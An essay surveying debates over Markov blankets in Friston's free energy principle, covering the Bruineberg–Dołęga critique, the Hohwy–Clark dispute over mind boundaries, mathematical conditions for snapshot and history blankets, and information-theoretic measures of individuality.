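Finding a Markov blanket starts with a causal graph that somebody has to draw, so the blanket might be only a feature of the drawing. But since about 2012, many neuroscientists and philosophers have treated blankets as the actual edges of cells, brains and people. Most of them work with the free energy principle, a theory of living systems developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this use of blankets confuses a statistical tool with a physical boundary. The journal published their article with 35 commentaries, and the commentators disagreed widely.

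### How a shortcut became a boundary

Bruineberg and colleagues begin with the original use of Markov blankets, which was to simplify inference. In their version of Pearl's burglar-alarm example, a neighbour with tinnitus phones the owner when he hears the alarm, and sometimes when it is silent. Anyone estimating whether he will phone needs to know only the states of the alarm and his tinnitus, and can ignore what set the alarm off.

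In a large network this saves a lot of work. Computers often cannot calculate the exact probabilities of hidden causes, so they start with a rough estimate for each variable and repeatedly use the others to improve it. An earlier draft of *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* includes a network with 18 hidden variables. Improving one estimate would normally mean averaging over the other 17 variables, but for one variable the blanket reduces this to six. Using this shortcut does not require believing that those six variables form a surface around anything.

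Friston applies the same mathematics to organisms. On his theory, an organism is in the position of a data analyst: it receives sensory input, y, and has to estimate the hidden causes of that input, x. Its estimate is a probability distribution, q(x), and its free energy is

F = −ln p(y) + D

The first term measures how improbable the input is according to the organism's model of the world. D measures how far q(x) is from the best estimate the model allows, p(x|y), and is never negative. An organism can lower F through perception, which improves the estimate and shrinks D, or by acting to make its input more probable. For example, someone whose model predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees can respond to feeling cold by putting on a coat. According to the principle, any system that keeps itself going has to keep F low, or at least behave as if it did.

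The theory needs a line between the system that estimates and the things it estimates, and Friston draws it with a Markov blanket. In *Life as we know it* (2013), he found blankets in a simulation of jostling particles and compared them to the edges of simple living things. He calls the variables inside the blanket internal states and those beyond it external states. The blanket itself consists of sensory states, which external states directly affect, and active states, which they don't. The internal states then count as inferring the external ones from the states of the blanket.

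### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a Pearl blanket, the original statistical notion, from a Friston blanket, the newer one. A Pearl blanket is a set of variables in a model, while Friston blankets, if any exist, are parts of the world that separate systems from their surroundings. They compare the two to contour lines and rivers, which both appear on a map although only the rivers exist in the landscape. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model of an organism is therefore not enough to conclude that the organism has a Friston blanket.

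They document how easily people slip from treating a Markov blanket as part of a model to treating it as part of the world. In a 2018 paper, Micah Allen and Friston write that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", which could be a remark about modelling. On the next page, they write that a system's existence depends on conserving "its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". Others write that blankets *induce* independence between inside and outside. On Pearl's definition, a blanket is just a set of variables given which the independence holds, and it does not make anything independent.

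This matters because people have used Markov blankets to answer old questions about where minds and organisms end. Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others wrote in 2019 that their claims about boundaries were about what exists, and that they were letting living systems "carve out their own boundaries". The earlier draft also quotes Ramstead and co-authors on "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". It is hard to see how an organism carves out its own boundary if the researcher places the blanket.

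Bruineberg and colleagues think two research programmes have become mixed up. In the first, which they call inference *with* a model, scientists might record people's brain activity and eye movements to find out which model of the visual world their brains use. This involves the world, the person's model of it, and the scientists' model of the person. Pearl blankets can appear in either model, and their use there is uncontroversial. In the second, inference *within* a model, the scientist draws the agent and its environment as parts of one network and tries to explain how one part infers the state of the other. Here the blanket is supposed to be a physical part of the agent.

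### The doctor's hammer

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, motor neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, and somebody else could move the leg by kicking it. The causal arrows are:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons
patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons
spinal neurons → leg movement
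someone else's kick → leg movement

Suppose the motor command from the patient's brain is the only variable inside the blanket. Its parent is the patient's intention and its child is the firing of the spinal neurons. The firing has another parent, the hammer, so the recipe puts the hammer in the patient's blanket.

The hammer is included for the same reason as the power supply in the heating example. If the neurons fire when the hammer hasn't struck, the signal must have come from the patient's brain, so we can infer more about the brain's command if we know whether the hammer struck than we can from the spinal neurons alone.

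By Friston's 2013 rule, the hammer is one of the patient's sensory states, because an external state (the doctor's intention) directly affects it. Most people would call it medical equipment. According to the earlier draft, writers on the free energy principle handle such "other parents" inconsistently, and several don't mention them. Leaving them out gives a more natural picture of sensing and acting, but the remaining variables may then fail to make the inside and outside conditionally independent, which was the reason for using a blanket.

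It might seem that the example simply puts the wrong variable inside. Moving the spinal neurons inside makes things worse, because the hammer is now a direct parent and the stranger's kick joins it in the blanket as another parent of the leg movement. Bruineberg and colleagues work through the first two rows of this table, and the same recipe gives the others:

| Put inside | Blanket | Left outside |
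|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | Doctor's intention, leg movement, kick |
| Spinal neurons | Motor command, hammer, leg movement, kick | Both intentions |
| All four of the patient's variables | Hammer, kick | Doctor's intention |
| Doctor's intention | Hammer | Everything else |
| Doctor's intention and hammer | Spinal neurons, motor command | Patient's intention, leg movement, kick |

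The last three rows show what happens when one agent acts on another. The hammer is in both the patient's blanket and the doctor's. If the hammer counts as part of the doctor, as Bohr's stick can count as part of the person holding it, then the doctor's blanket contains the patient's spinal neurons and a command from the patient's brain. The recipe treats the hammer blow and the command alike, since both are parents of the same signal. A causal chain from either person can produce the same kick, and the arrows in the graph don't mark which chain belongs to whom, so someone has to add that information.

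A more detailed graph seems to help at first. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches the thigh muscle, and a sensory nerve carries a signal from the muscle to the motor neurons in the spinal cord. With these steps added, the blanket around the motor command contains the nerve signal, and the hammer is outside it, where most people would put it.

But the modeller doesn't have to stop there. The nerve meets the motor neurons at a synapse, so the chemicals released there are closer still. Michael Anderson, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, thinks this path ends at "the chemicals at the nearest synapse, or the ions at the last gate". Adding steps moves the boundary further into the patient, and removing them moves it outward. In a graph without the hammer, the doctor's intention acts directly on the spinal neurons and so becomes part of the patient's blanket. But if the whole patient is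 inside the boundary, adding detail about tendons and nerves leaves the hammer in the blanket, because it is still a parent of the stretched tendon.

Modellers normally choose the level of detail by weighing how well a model fits the data against how complicated it is. That is a sensible way to choose a model for predicting whether a leg will kick, but it also makes the blanket depend on the data. Data from a brain scanner that cannot distinguish individual neurons cannot support a model with one variable for each neuron, whatever the neurons are doing.

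The causes come in the same order in all these graphs, from the doctor's intention to the hammer, the stretched muscle and then the nerve signal. Only the last link before the patient begins is different. The example therefore shows that conditional independence alone can't pick out the patient's skin as the boundary, though it doesn't show that a boundary can go anywhere.

The example is also limited because it describes a single event in a graph without loops, whereas newer versions of the principle define blankets for systems that change continuously and have settled into a statistically steady pattern. Bruineberg and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the blankets in their example as "naive". The hammer example is therefore a stronger objection to the popular account than to the latest mathematics. But the newer versions still require someone to choose the internal states. Friston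 and co-authors wrote in 2021 that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", and that choosing different internal states gives a different partition.

### The dilemma

Defenders of the principle therefore face a dilemma, according to Bruineberg and colleagues. The mathematics of Pearl blankets is sound, but it doesn't reveal where an agent ends. Using Friston blankets requires further assumptions to connect the mathematics to the world, and all the interesting conclusions may come from those assumptions.

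Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways of connecting the mathematics to the world. One is literalism, which holds that the world itself is a network made up of smaller networks with their own blankets. This view is coherent, but it is a premise of the argument, so nobody can claim to have derived it from the mathematics.

A realist holds only that blankets in a good model represent real boundaries. But it is hard to say which model is right without first deciding what the system is. Some realists answer that the blankets that matter surround systems that minimize free energy, or that minimize it the most. This rules out few systems, since researchers have described the Watt governor on a steam engine as minimizing free energy, and have drawn blankets around the Earth's climate and enzyme reactions. A realist could accept that steam engines have minds, but few would want to.

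An instrumentalist claims only that Markov blankets are useful for describing the world. This avoids having to show that blankets exist in the world, but it also means that they cannot settle where an agent ends. Someone who finds it useful to describe a person as ending at the skull has not refuted someone who finds it useful to include the person's notebook.

A theory can need extra assumptions without being defective. Newton's equations do not identify which lumps of matter are planets, so astronomers need other reasons for treating Jupiter as one body. Bruineberg and colleagues object to presenting a conclusion about boundaries as a mathematical result when it depends on premises that nobody has defended. Their argument does not prove that Friston blankets don't exist.

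### What the commentators said

One commentator replied that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to become an instrumentalist. The point about single boundaries seems right, since a liver cell, a liver and a person can all have real boundaries, although each lies inside the next. Finding many blankets in a system therefore doesn't prove that none of them is real. But the reply is less useful to anyone who hoped that blankets would settle where the mind ends, because the choice among boundaries then depends on the extra assumptions.

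Kiefer and Hohwy also defend a realist view in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Structural realists generally hold that a successful model can capture how things are related even if its elements don't correspond to separate objects. A map of an underground railway shows the stations in the correct order, though its straight lines don't follow the shape of the tunnels. In the knee-jerk example, a structural realist could treat the order of the causes as a fact about the world. That fact would constrain where the patient ends, but several links in the chain would remain candidates for the boundary.

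Other commentators thought the article hadn't gone far enough. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they don't serve the purpose their defenders intend. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, add that a system with feedback can have a physical boundary and still lack a Markov blanket. Allen (2022), in *The seductive allure of cargo cult computationalism*, agreed with the criticism, even though it targets the wording of a 2018 paper he co-wrote. He complained that researchers often take an existing model, change its settings and present it as a new model of something like emotion, and he included his own work among the examples.

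Another commentary distinguishes observing from intervening. To learn what its actions do, an agent must treat them as coming from outside the system it is learning about. Even rats distinguish a light that signals food from a light they switched on themselves. But one agent's intervention is just another event in the world to a different agent, as the doctor's hammer blow is to the patient. The commentators conclude that the blankets that matter for thinking belong to an agent's model of itself and its surroundings. On that view, a blanket could be a real feature of the agent's mind without being the agent's physical boundary.

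In *The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues ask whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what using Friston blankets commits someone to, and what Friston blankets can explain. They end by criticizing the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

Some of the principle's supporters now make weaker claims. In 2019 Ramstead described organisms as carving out their own boundaries, but his 2025 paper with Beck treats a blanket as only a possible division of a system. Beck and Ramstead prefer divisions with simple dynamics. They state this preference openly, and it is an extra assumption of the kind the dilemma requires. It also brings their position close to Dennett's view of real patterns.

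### One sealed boundary or several that move

The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark accept that agents have Markov blankets but disagree about where the mind ends. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Clark sets out Hohwy's view and argues against it.

Hohwy places the mind's boundary where the senses deliver their input and where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord. The rest of the body is outside. Once the states of this blanket are known, nothing beyond it helps to predict what the mind will do, so the mind has to infer everything outside the blanket. In the knee-jerk example, the patient's intention and motor command would be inside. The blanket in the detailed graph is then the sensory nerve signal and the spinal neurons, which fits Hohwy's description well, while in the simpler graph it is the spinal neurons and the hammer.

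Hohwy uses this boundary against the extended mind, the idea that objects outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Clark and David Chalmers introduced the idea in 1998 with the example of Otto, whose memory is impaired and who relies on a notebook for facts that other people remember. Hohwy takes the mind's basic task to be reducing errors in prediction, and he doubts that a notebook does any of this. Clark replies that a part doesn't have to do what the whole does. Some birds, for example, swallow stones that are inert but help to keep the bird alive by grinding up food in its gizzard.

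Hohwy also objects that if the notebook were part of Otto's mind, it would be on both sides of a boundary, because Otto's brain also represents it as an object in the world. That would give two overlapping agents, one with the notebook and one without. Clark answers with the example of a blind person's cane. While the person is using the cane, it determines what evidence reaches them. If they lose it, it becomes an object to search for. Clark concludes that a single agent can have different boundaries at different times, so there is no need to count two agents.

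Clark's best evidence that boundaries can move comes from insects that change form. A caterpillar crawls and eats leaves, then becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar. The insect survives the change, but its arrangement of sensory and active states does not. Clark therefore identifies the agent with the whole process, much as Meincke does with pregnancy. (Cell membranes raise a milder version of the problem, since they last while their molecules are replaced.) If he is right, having the same blanket can't be what makes something the same agent over time.

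But the caterpillar example does little to show that a notebook can fall within a person's boundary. It shows that an organism's boundary can change, but at each stage the boundary still goes around a living body. Hohwy can accept this and still maintain that the system that keeps its prediction errors low, averaged over a long period, is the ordinary organism, since people pick up notebooks and put them down again. Clark replies that learning to use tools is as normal for humans as metamorphosis is for butterflies. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how long and how reliably a person must use a tool before it counts as part of them, and the mathematics of Markov blankets doesn't set that threshold.

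Clark makes a similar point about the body. In one experiment, people whose faces had been stiffened by Botox were slower to read emotional sentences, such as one about a close friend going into hospital. In a follow-up, a gel that increased feedback from the face made reading faster. Facial movement therefore affects how people process emotional language, but it could be part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark writes that translating this into a question about whether the face is inside the mind's blanket "goes no way at all towards providing an answer". People contain blankets within blankets, so one would still have to determine which of them encloses the mind.

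In Clark's view, "no blanket or set of blankets is privileged in and of itself", and the choice among them depends on what someone wants to explain. He can therefore defend a boundary around Otto and the notebook, but he can't say that Hohwy's boundary is mistaken, only that it isn't the only one. Hohwy and Clark apply the same formal idea to the same creatures and reach different boundaries because they start with different views of what a mind is. That supports the suspicion of Bruineberg and colleagues that the blanket itself doesn't determine where the boundary goes.

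Hohwy argues that the mind can't tell whether its input comes from a real arm or from an evil demon that simulates one. Clark accepts this for any boundary one chooses, including one that takes in the notebook. But Hohwy also points out that the demon would have to respond to the agent. When the agent tries to raise its arm, the demon must supply the matching sensations, or the agent's predictions will fail. The agent and the demon therefore each control part of what the other does, even though the agent can learn about the demon only through the blanket. A Markov blanket restricts the route by which two systems influence each other, but not how strong that influence is.

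## Mathematical results on when a Markov blanket exists

Aguilera and Buckley's remark that a system with feedback can have a physical boundary but no Markov blanket is based on calculations that several groups published between 2020 and 2022. Distinguishing three similar-sounding properties makes the dispute easier to follow.

### A wall with a heater in it

Two rooms share an insulated wall with a heater built into it. Heat can get from one room to the other only by way of the heater, and someone in another building controls the heater without checking either room. Let x and y be the temperatures of the two rooms and b the temperature of the heater, each measured from its average. A simple model is

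dx/dt = −x + cb + noise
db/dt = −b + noise
dy/dt = −y + cb + noise

The constant c sets how strongly the heater affects the rooms. The three noise terms are independent and equally strong, and they represent random disturbances, such as someone opening a window. The first room is the inside, the heater is the boundary, and the second room is the outside. The mathematics would be the same if the inside were an agent.

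The three properties are:

- **No direct coupling.** The equation for x doesn't contain y, and the equation for y doesn't contain x.
- **A snapshot blanket.** After a long time the system reaches a steady state, in which the temperatures still fluctuate but the probability of each combination stops changing. There is a snapshot blanket if, in the steady state, x and y are conditionally independent given b *at the same moment*.
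- **A history blanket.** The whole history of x is conditionally independent of the whole history of y, given the whole history of b.

(The last two names are descriptive, not standard.)

The rooms aren't directly coupled, but they don't have a snapshot blanket. Suppose the heater is lukewarm now. If the first room is hot, the heater was probably hot an hour ago, so the second room is probably hot too. Given the heater's present temperature, the correlation between the rooms is c²/(c² + 4), which is 0.0025 when c is 0.1, 0.2 when c is 1, and 0.8 when c is 4.

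The two rooms do have a history blanket. Someone with a complete record of the heater's temperature can learn nothing more about the second room by observing the first, because the only things still unknown about each room are its own disturbances.

The two sides are dependent in the snapshot because influence passed through the boundary earlier, and this dependence grows as the coupling gets stronger. No influence gets around the heater, so an observer would be wrong to conclude from the snapshot that the boundary leaks.

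### The critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai

Friston's 2013 paper defined a Markov blanket by which variables directly affect which others. Later papers defined it by conditional independence in the steady state, and one of them claimed that the first property implies the second. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither implies the other.

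Each of their two counterexamples has four variables: one outside, one sensory, one active and one inside. In the first, the inside and outside variables have no direct coupling, and every influence that the 2013 definition allows has the same strength. In the steady state, the inside and outside variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 once both boundary variables are known. In the second, the inside and outside variables affect each other directly, but there is still a snapshot blanket because the direct and indirect effects cancel out. They cancel when the strength of the direct influence is exactly the solution of a fifth-degree equation, about −0.08.

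The second counterexample needs careful tuning, but the first is typical of its family, because with one coupling strength fixed, a snapshot blanket appears only at a few isolated values of the other. Both examples assume linear equations and Gaussian noise, but a single exception is enough to refute a general implication.

Biehl and colleagues also criticized the step from blankets to inference, because even in a system with both properties, the beliefs the theory attributes to the inside can be arbitrarily far from the correct ones. They left open whether the theory could be repaired.

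In their reply, *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Friston, Da Costa and Parr accept that neither property generally implies the other. They say that the principle applies only to systems with both, and that early versions did not make this explicit. (On inference, they answer that approximate inference always allows some error, and that newer versions attribute beliefs to the average internal state for each state of the blanket.) Their position is consistent, but they can no longer assume that a system with a physical boundary has a blanket, so researchers have to check whether a given cell or brain has one.

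### Equilibrium and circulation

There is an important class of systems in which no direct coupling does guarantee a snapshot blanket. Suppose someone switches the heater off, so that it is only a lump of metal that exchanges heat with both rooms, while the rooms lose heat to the outdoors:

dx/dt = −2x + b + noise
db/dt = x − 2b + y + noise
dy/dt = b − 2y + noise

Each room now affects the heater exactly as much as the heater affects the room. With equally strong noise, the system settles into equilibrium, so a film of it would be as likely forwards as backwards. At equilibrium, the probability of a state depends only on its energy. The energy here is the sum of a term in x and b and a term in b and y, so the two rooms are independent once b is known.

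Living things are not at equilibrium, because they keep taking in energy and giving off waste. In a system like that, the average motion has two components. One pulls the system towards more probable states. The other, called solenoidal flow, carries it around between equally probable ones, as a marble might circle the side of a bowl at a constant height. For linear systems the relationship is

J = (Q − Γ)H

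J is the matrix of direct influences, Γ gives the strength of the noise, and Q describes the circulation. H is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. In a Gaussian system, a zero in H means that the two corresponding variables are conditionally independent given all the others. Without circulation, and with independent noise, J and H have zeros in the same places. With circulation, each entry of J is a sum of several products, so it can be zero even when the matching entry of H is not.

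Friston, Da Costa and Parr therefore add a condition that rules out circulation linking the inside and active variables with the outside and sensory ones. In their main derivation, they get this condition by assuming that the blanket exists and that two further independences hold, one between active and outside variables and the other between sensory and inside variables. The result describes systems that have blankets, but it doesn't explain why a real organism would be one of them.

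Biehl and colleagues show that under a stricter version of the condition, which rules out almost all circulation between the four groups, the variables must form a chain from outside to sensory to active to inside. The sensory variables then no longer act directly on the inside, although that direct influence was supposed to make them sensory. Friston and colleagues reply that this arrangement may be common where influences are short-range, as in a cell whose active states lie beneath its surface.

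### How common snapshot blankets are

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, asks how often snapshot blankets occur in the simplest systems that could have them. The analysis assumes linear equations, weak coupling, equally strong noise in every variable and a steady state. To a first approximation, every such system without direct coupling has a blanket. In the next approximation, the entry of H that links inside and outside is

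−(1/4σ²) (C_ys C_xs + C_ya C_xa)

where σ² is the strength of the noise, and C_ys, for example, is the direct effect of the sensory variable s on the outside variable y. Each product is non-zero when a single boundary variable drives both sides, as the working heater does. For a blanket, the two products must cancel or both be zero.

Both are zero if influence runs in a one-way circle, from the outside to the sensory variables, to the inside, to the active variables, and back to the outside, because no boundary variable then drives both sides. They are also zero in some systems whose boundary has two layers. But with stronger coupling, the dependence generally returns even in these cases, unless every influence is matched by an equal one in the other direction. Aguilera and colleagues think such symmetry is unlikely in living things, which need to affect their surroundings differently from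 how their surroundings affect them. This is plausible, but they don't measure it in any organism.

Friston objected that linear systems are poor models of living ones. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues then tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022). Co-author Conor Heins had also worked with Friston.

The first system was a pair of Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations known for chaotic behavior. One variable from each set affects its counterpart in the other, and these two variables are the proposed blanket. Friston and co-authors had reported a blanket in this system in *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets*, after approximating the steady state with a Gaussian distribution. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million runs without that approximation and found that the inside and outside variables still shared information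 given the blanket. Their estimate used a histogram with about 244 million cells, and having so many more cells than runs can make independent variables look dependent. But the same method gave a result close to zero when they removed the coupling, so the dependence is probably real.

They add that Friston and his colleagues claimed a blanket only for the Gaussian approximation, not for the chaotic system itself. The blanket was in the model and not in the system it described, which is a clear example of the distinction Bruineberg and colleagues draw.

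The second system had six switches that influenced one another at random, few enough to calculate every probability exactly. When all the influences were equal and symmetric, the system had a perfect snapshot blanket. Across 10,000 networks with asymmetric influences, the further a network was from equilibrium, the more information its inside and outside shared given the blanket. The effect was especially strong near the transition between ordered and disordered behavior.

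### Whether large systems are different

Six variables are very few, and defenders of the principle argue that blankets become common in large systems. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree with the critics that an absence of direct coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket, and they work out exactly when it does. Their result allows nonlinear equations but requires a Gaussian steady state and constant, independent noise. In the linear case, with the restricted circulation that Friston and his co-authors proposed, inside and outside are independent if and only if

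Q_ys H_sx = 0

Here Q_ys is the circulation between the outside and the sensory variables, and H_sx is the dependence between the sensory variables and the inside.

If influences are local, each outside variable circulates with only a few sensory variables, and each inside variable depends on only a few. In a large system these two sets of sensory variables will rarely overlap, so the product will usually be zero. For example, if each set contains 3 variables picked at random from 100, the chance of no overlap is 91%, compared with 29% if they are picked from 10.

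But this is the chance for a single pair of variables, and an exact blanket needs every pair to pass. With 100 variables inside and 100 outside, there are 10,000 pairs, of which roughly 900 would fail. The lists also aren't random in a real object, because variables just inside and just outside a surface are near the same part of it. Heins and Da Costa say that whether blankets are rare depends on which systems one expects to meet, and that researchers still need to test the locality assumption on realistic models.

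*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment that defends the principle, describes a weaker kind of blanket, a soft blanket, which allows some dependence. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, with zero meaning the blanket is perfect. This seems sensible, since the rooms with c = 0.1 have something very close to a blanket. But someone must then decide how much dependence is too much, as with the firmness of the grip on Bohr's stick.

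### From snapshots to histories

Recent versions of the theory mostly avoid these problems by using history blankets. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, assume neither a steady state nor linear equations. They require the noise terms to be independent and no variable's equation to contain both inside and outside variables.

The proof relies on how the probability of a history breaks up. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of that probability is a sum with one term for each variable, which measures how far the variable strayed from what its equation predicts. Each term involves only the variables in that equation. If no equation contains both inside and outside variables, then once the boundary's history is fixed the sum splits into a part about the inside and a part about the outside, which makes the two independent. (Friston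 and his co-authors also assume that the noise is smooth, and for nonlinear equations their method is accurate only over short times.)

The requirement also applies to the boundary's own equation. The switched-off heater fails it because db/dt contains both x and y. Suppose a record shows that the heater stayed unusually warm for a whole day. If the first room was cold that day, the second was probably hot. The same reasoning applied to the lamp and the two coins. Given the heater's complete history, the two rooms have a correlation of about −0.1, so the switched-off heater is a snapshot blanket but not a history blanket.

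The equations that Beck and Ramstead use also let both sides drive the same boundary variable, so they don't guarantee independent histories without a further restriction. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, start from the same form but add a restriction that is sufficient. They divide the boundary into sensory variables, which the inside doesn't drive, and active variables, which the outside doesn't drive. The same division works for the heater if each of its two faces has its own temperature.

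| System | Direct coupling of inside and outside | Snapshot blanket | History blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on, controlled from elsewhere | No | No | Yes |
| Heater off, one temperature | No | Yes | No |
| Heater off, a temperature for each face | No | Yes | Yes |
| Biehl and colleagues' tuned example | Yes | Yes | No |

The second and third rows describe the same piece of metal at different levels of detail. Whether the metal provides a history blanket depends on how finely the observer models it.

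Whether a system has a snapshot blanket can also depend on what the observer knows about its past. Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Markov Blankets*, start from a puzzle about memory. If the state of the retina separates the brain from the scene in front of it, the brain should lose all information about the scene when the eyes close. They answer that a snapshot blanket describes a system only once its starting conditions no longer matter. In their simulated system, which had a snapshot blanket, inside and outside became dependent for a while after a known starting state, and then the dependence faded. So an observer who knows a past state and one who doesn't can disagree about whether the system has a blanket now, and both can be correct.

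History blankets are much easier to guarantee than snapshot blankets, but finding one is less informative. The conditional independence follows almost immediately from the form of the equations, so anyone who can write equations of the right form has found a blanket. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa even define an object as something that has a history blanket for some period. Where an agent ends then depends on which variables we choose to write the equations in.

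### The same system in other variables

The switched-off heater shows how much depends on the choice of variables. In the order x, b, y, its precision matrix has the rows

(2, −1, 0)
(−1, 2, −1)
(0, −1, 2)

The zero means that b separates x from y. Now describe the same system with u = x + y/2 in place of x. The rows become

(2, −1, −1)
(−1, 2, −1/2)
(−1, −1/2, 5/2)

The zero has become −1. Given b, the variables u and y share about 0.16 bits of information, so b no longer separates the two sides. The change of variables loses no information, because x is just u minus half of y, and both descriptions give the same predictions.

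The probabilities don't determine which of x and u is the pure variable and which is the mixture. Someone who started with x could object that u mixes the outside into the inside, but someone who started with u could make the same objection to x, since x equals u − y/2.

Requiring independent noise rules out u, because its noise includes half of the noise in y, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. When the two rooms have equally strong noise, the sum of their temperatures, x + y, and the difference, x − y, also have independent noise. The heater interacts only with the sum, and the difference isn't coupled to anything. By every statistical test in this debate, the heater and the sum are one system and the difference is another. A preference for simple dynamics would also favor this description, although nobody would call the difference between two temperatures an object.

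Locality in space is a better reason to reject the sum and difference as variables. Measuring the temperature x takes a thermometer in one room, while measuring the sum or the difference takes one in both. This physical fact doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, but using it to choose variables adds an assumption, because the precision matrix contains no information about location. Scientists also don't always prefer local variables. Biologists could hardly describe a nerve cell without the voltage across its membrane, which is a difference between inside and outside.

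Another criterion could be which variables someone can set separately. A person can warm the first room without changing the second, but changing y while keeping u fixed requires an opposite change in x. That favors x over u. However, what counts as a single action depends on the available equipment. A heat pump that moves heat from one room to the other changes the difference but not the sum. One could reply that the pump has to be connected to both rooms, but this again relies on locality.

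### An agent that moves

If locality determines which variables are the right ones, the natural choice is one variable for each point in space and time, recording what is there. Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no Markov blanket made of these variables can follow an agent as it moves.

Suppose a walker is on a line with a left, middle and right position. It starts in the middle, smells food on one side or the other with equal probability, and steps towards it. There are six variables, because each position has one before the step and one after. A boundary that encloses the walker must include the middle position before the step. If the only position it includes after the step is the left one, then half the time it encloses an empty position and the walker is outside. If it includes both the left and the right, it always encloses the walker, but also an empty position.

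The problem gets worse with time. On a longer line, a walker that takes ten such steps could occupy any of 66 combinations of place and time, but it occupies only 11 of them on any one run. The problem arises when the path depends on what the walker meets, as it does for nearly everything people call an agent. If the walker always stepped right, a fixed set of points could follow it exactly.

A Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, including the runs that didn't happen, so waiting to see which way the walker goes doesn't help. Demski concluded that the only way to avoid the problem is to start with variables that already represent the agent wherever it goes, and then the blanket isn't needed to find the agent. He was arguing mainly against a definition of boundaries by the researcher Andrew Critch.

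John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow. A blanket can be any variable that makes two parts of the world conditionally independent, not just a set of points in a graph, and a variable can be a function of the world's whole state. "What the walker smells" is a valid variable, even though its value sometimes comes from the left end of the line and sometimes from the right. Similarly, the temperature of someone's skin is well defined wherever they are. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm uses a related idea, with labels that move with the object.

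Wentworth then objected to his own reply. He said the account seems to leave something out, because anyone who knows which functions form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature and lighting together form a blanket doesn't tell anyone where the skin is. He added a note to his original argument accepting that it had wrongly assumed blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model.

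I think neither of them fully deals with the cost of this answer.

If any function of the world's state can be part of a blanket, then so can x + y/2 and the sum of two room temperatures. Wentworth's reply lets a blanket follow an agent, but it drops the restriction to local variables that ruled out the stranger descriptions of the heater.

Demski pointed out that defining a blanket with arbitrary functions of the world's state also loses causal direction. People who want to use blankets for agents usually want to distinguish inputs from outputs, which requires that direction. The arrows in a causal graph supply it, but an arbitrary function of the state has no arrows of its own, and it may not even be clear what setting its value would mean. For example, someone could raise "the temperature where the walker is" by heating the ground under the walker or by carrying the walker to a warmer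 spot, and the two would have different effects on where it goes next.

Another participant suggested building a coarse causal model on top of the detailed one, with a rule that translates each intervention on the detailed variables into an intervention on the coarse ones. This would restore the arrows wherever such a rule exists, but nobody in the discussion showed that one exists for variables that follow an agent around. Demski reported that Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it left a number of questions open.

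## Measuring how much coupled systems determine each other

The blanket index measures how close a boundary is to a perfect Markov blanket. Several researchers treat individuality itself as a matter of degree, based on how much of a system's next state comes from the system and how much from its surroundings.

### Splitting the credit for the next state

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, want a procedure that visitors to an unfamiliar planet could use to find individuals without knowing in advance what to look for. Membranes and reproduction are unreliable guides even on Earth. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and a virus can't complete its life cycle without a host cell's machinery. The paper proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. By this definition,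 something can be more or less of an individual, and individuals can exist inside other individuals, as cells do in a body.

They begin by dividing the measured variables into a system, S, and an environment, E. If S′ is the system's next state, I(S,E;S′) is the information that the present state of everything gives about it. There are two ways to split this total:

I(S,E;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(E;S′|S)
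I(S,E;S′) = I(E;S′) + I(S;S′|E)

The top line attributes to the system everything its own state predicts, and to the environment only what it adds to that prediction. The bottom line does the reverse. For example, a bear's body fat today and the date both help predict its body fat next month. The information they provide overlaps, because bears are fat in autumn. Both calculations are correct, but the overlap is attributed to the bear in the top line and to the date in the bottom line.

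Krakauer and colleagues turn three of these terms into measures of individuality:

- **Organismal individuality**, A* = I(S;S′), is how well the system's present state predicts its next one.
- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S;S′|E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(E;S′|S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. The letters stand for "non-closure".

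The names make more sense if we divide the information about the next state into four parts: what is available from either the system or the environment, only from the system, only from the environment, and only from the two together. A* is what is available from either one plus what is available only from the system. A is what is available only from the system plus what requires both. nC is what is available only from the environment plus what requires both.

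Sometimes all the information about a system's next state requires knowing both the system and its environment, as with the lamp that lights only when two fair coins match. If one coin is the system, the other is the environment, and the lamp shows the system's next state, then A* is 0, while A and nC are both 1 bit. This is the same bit counted twice, in A as colonial individuality and in nC as environmental determination.

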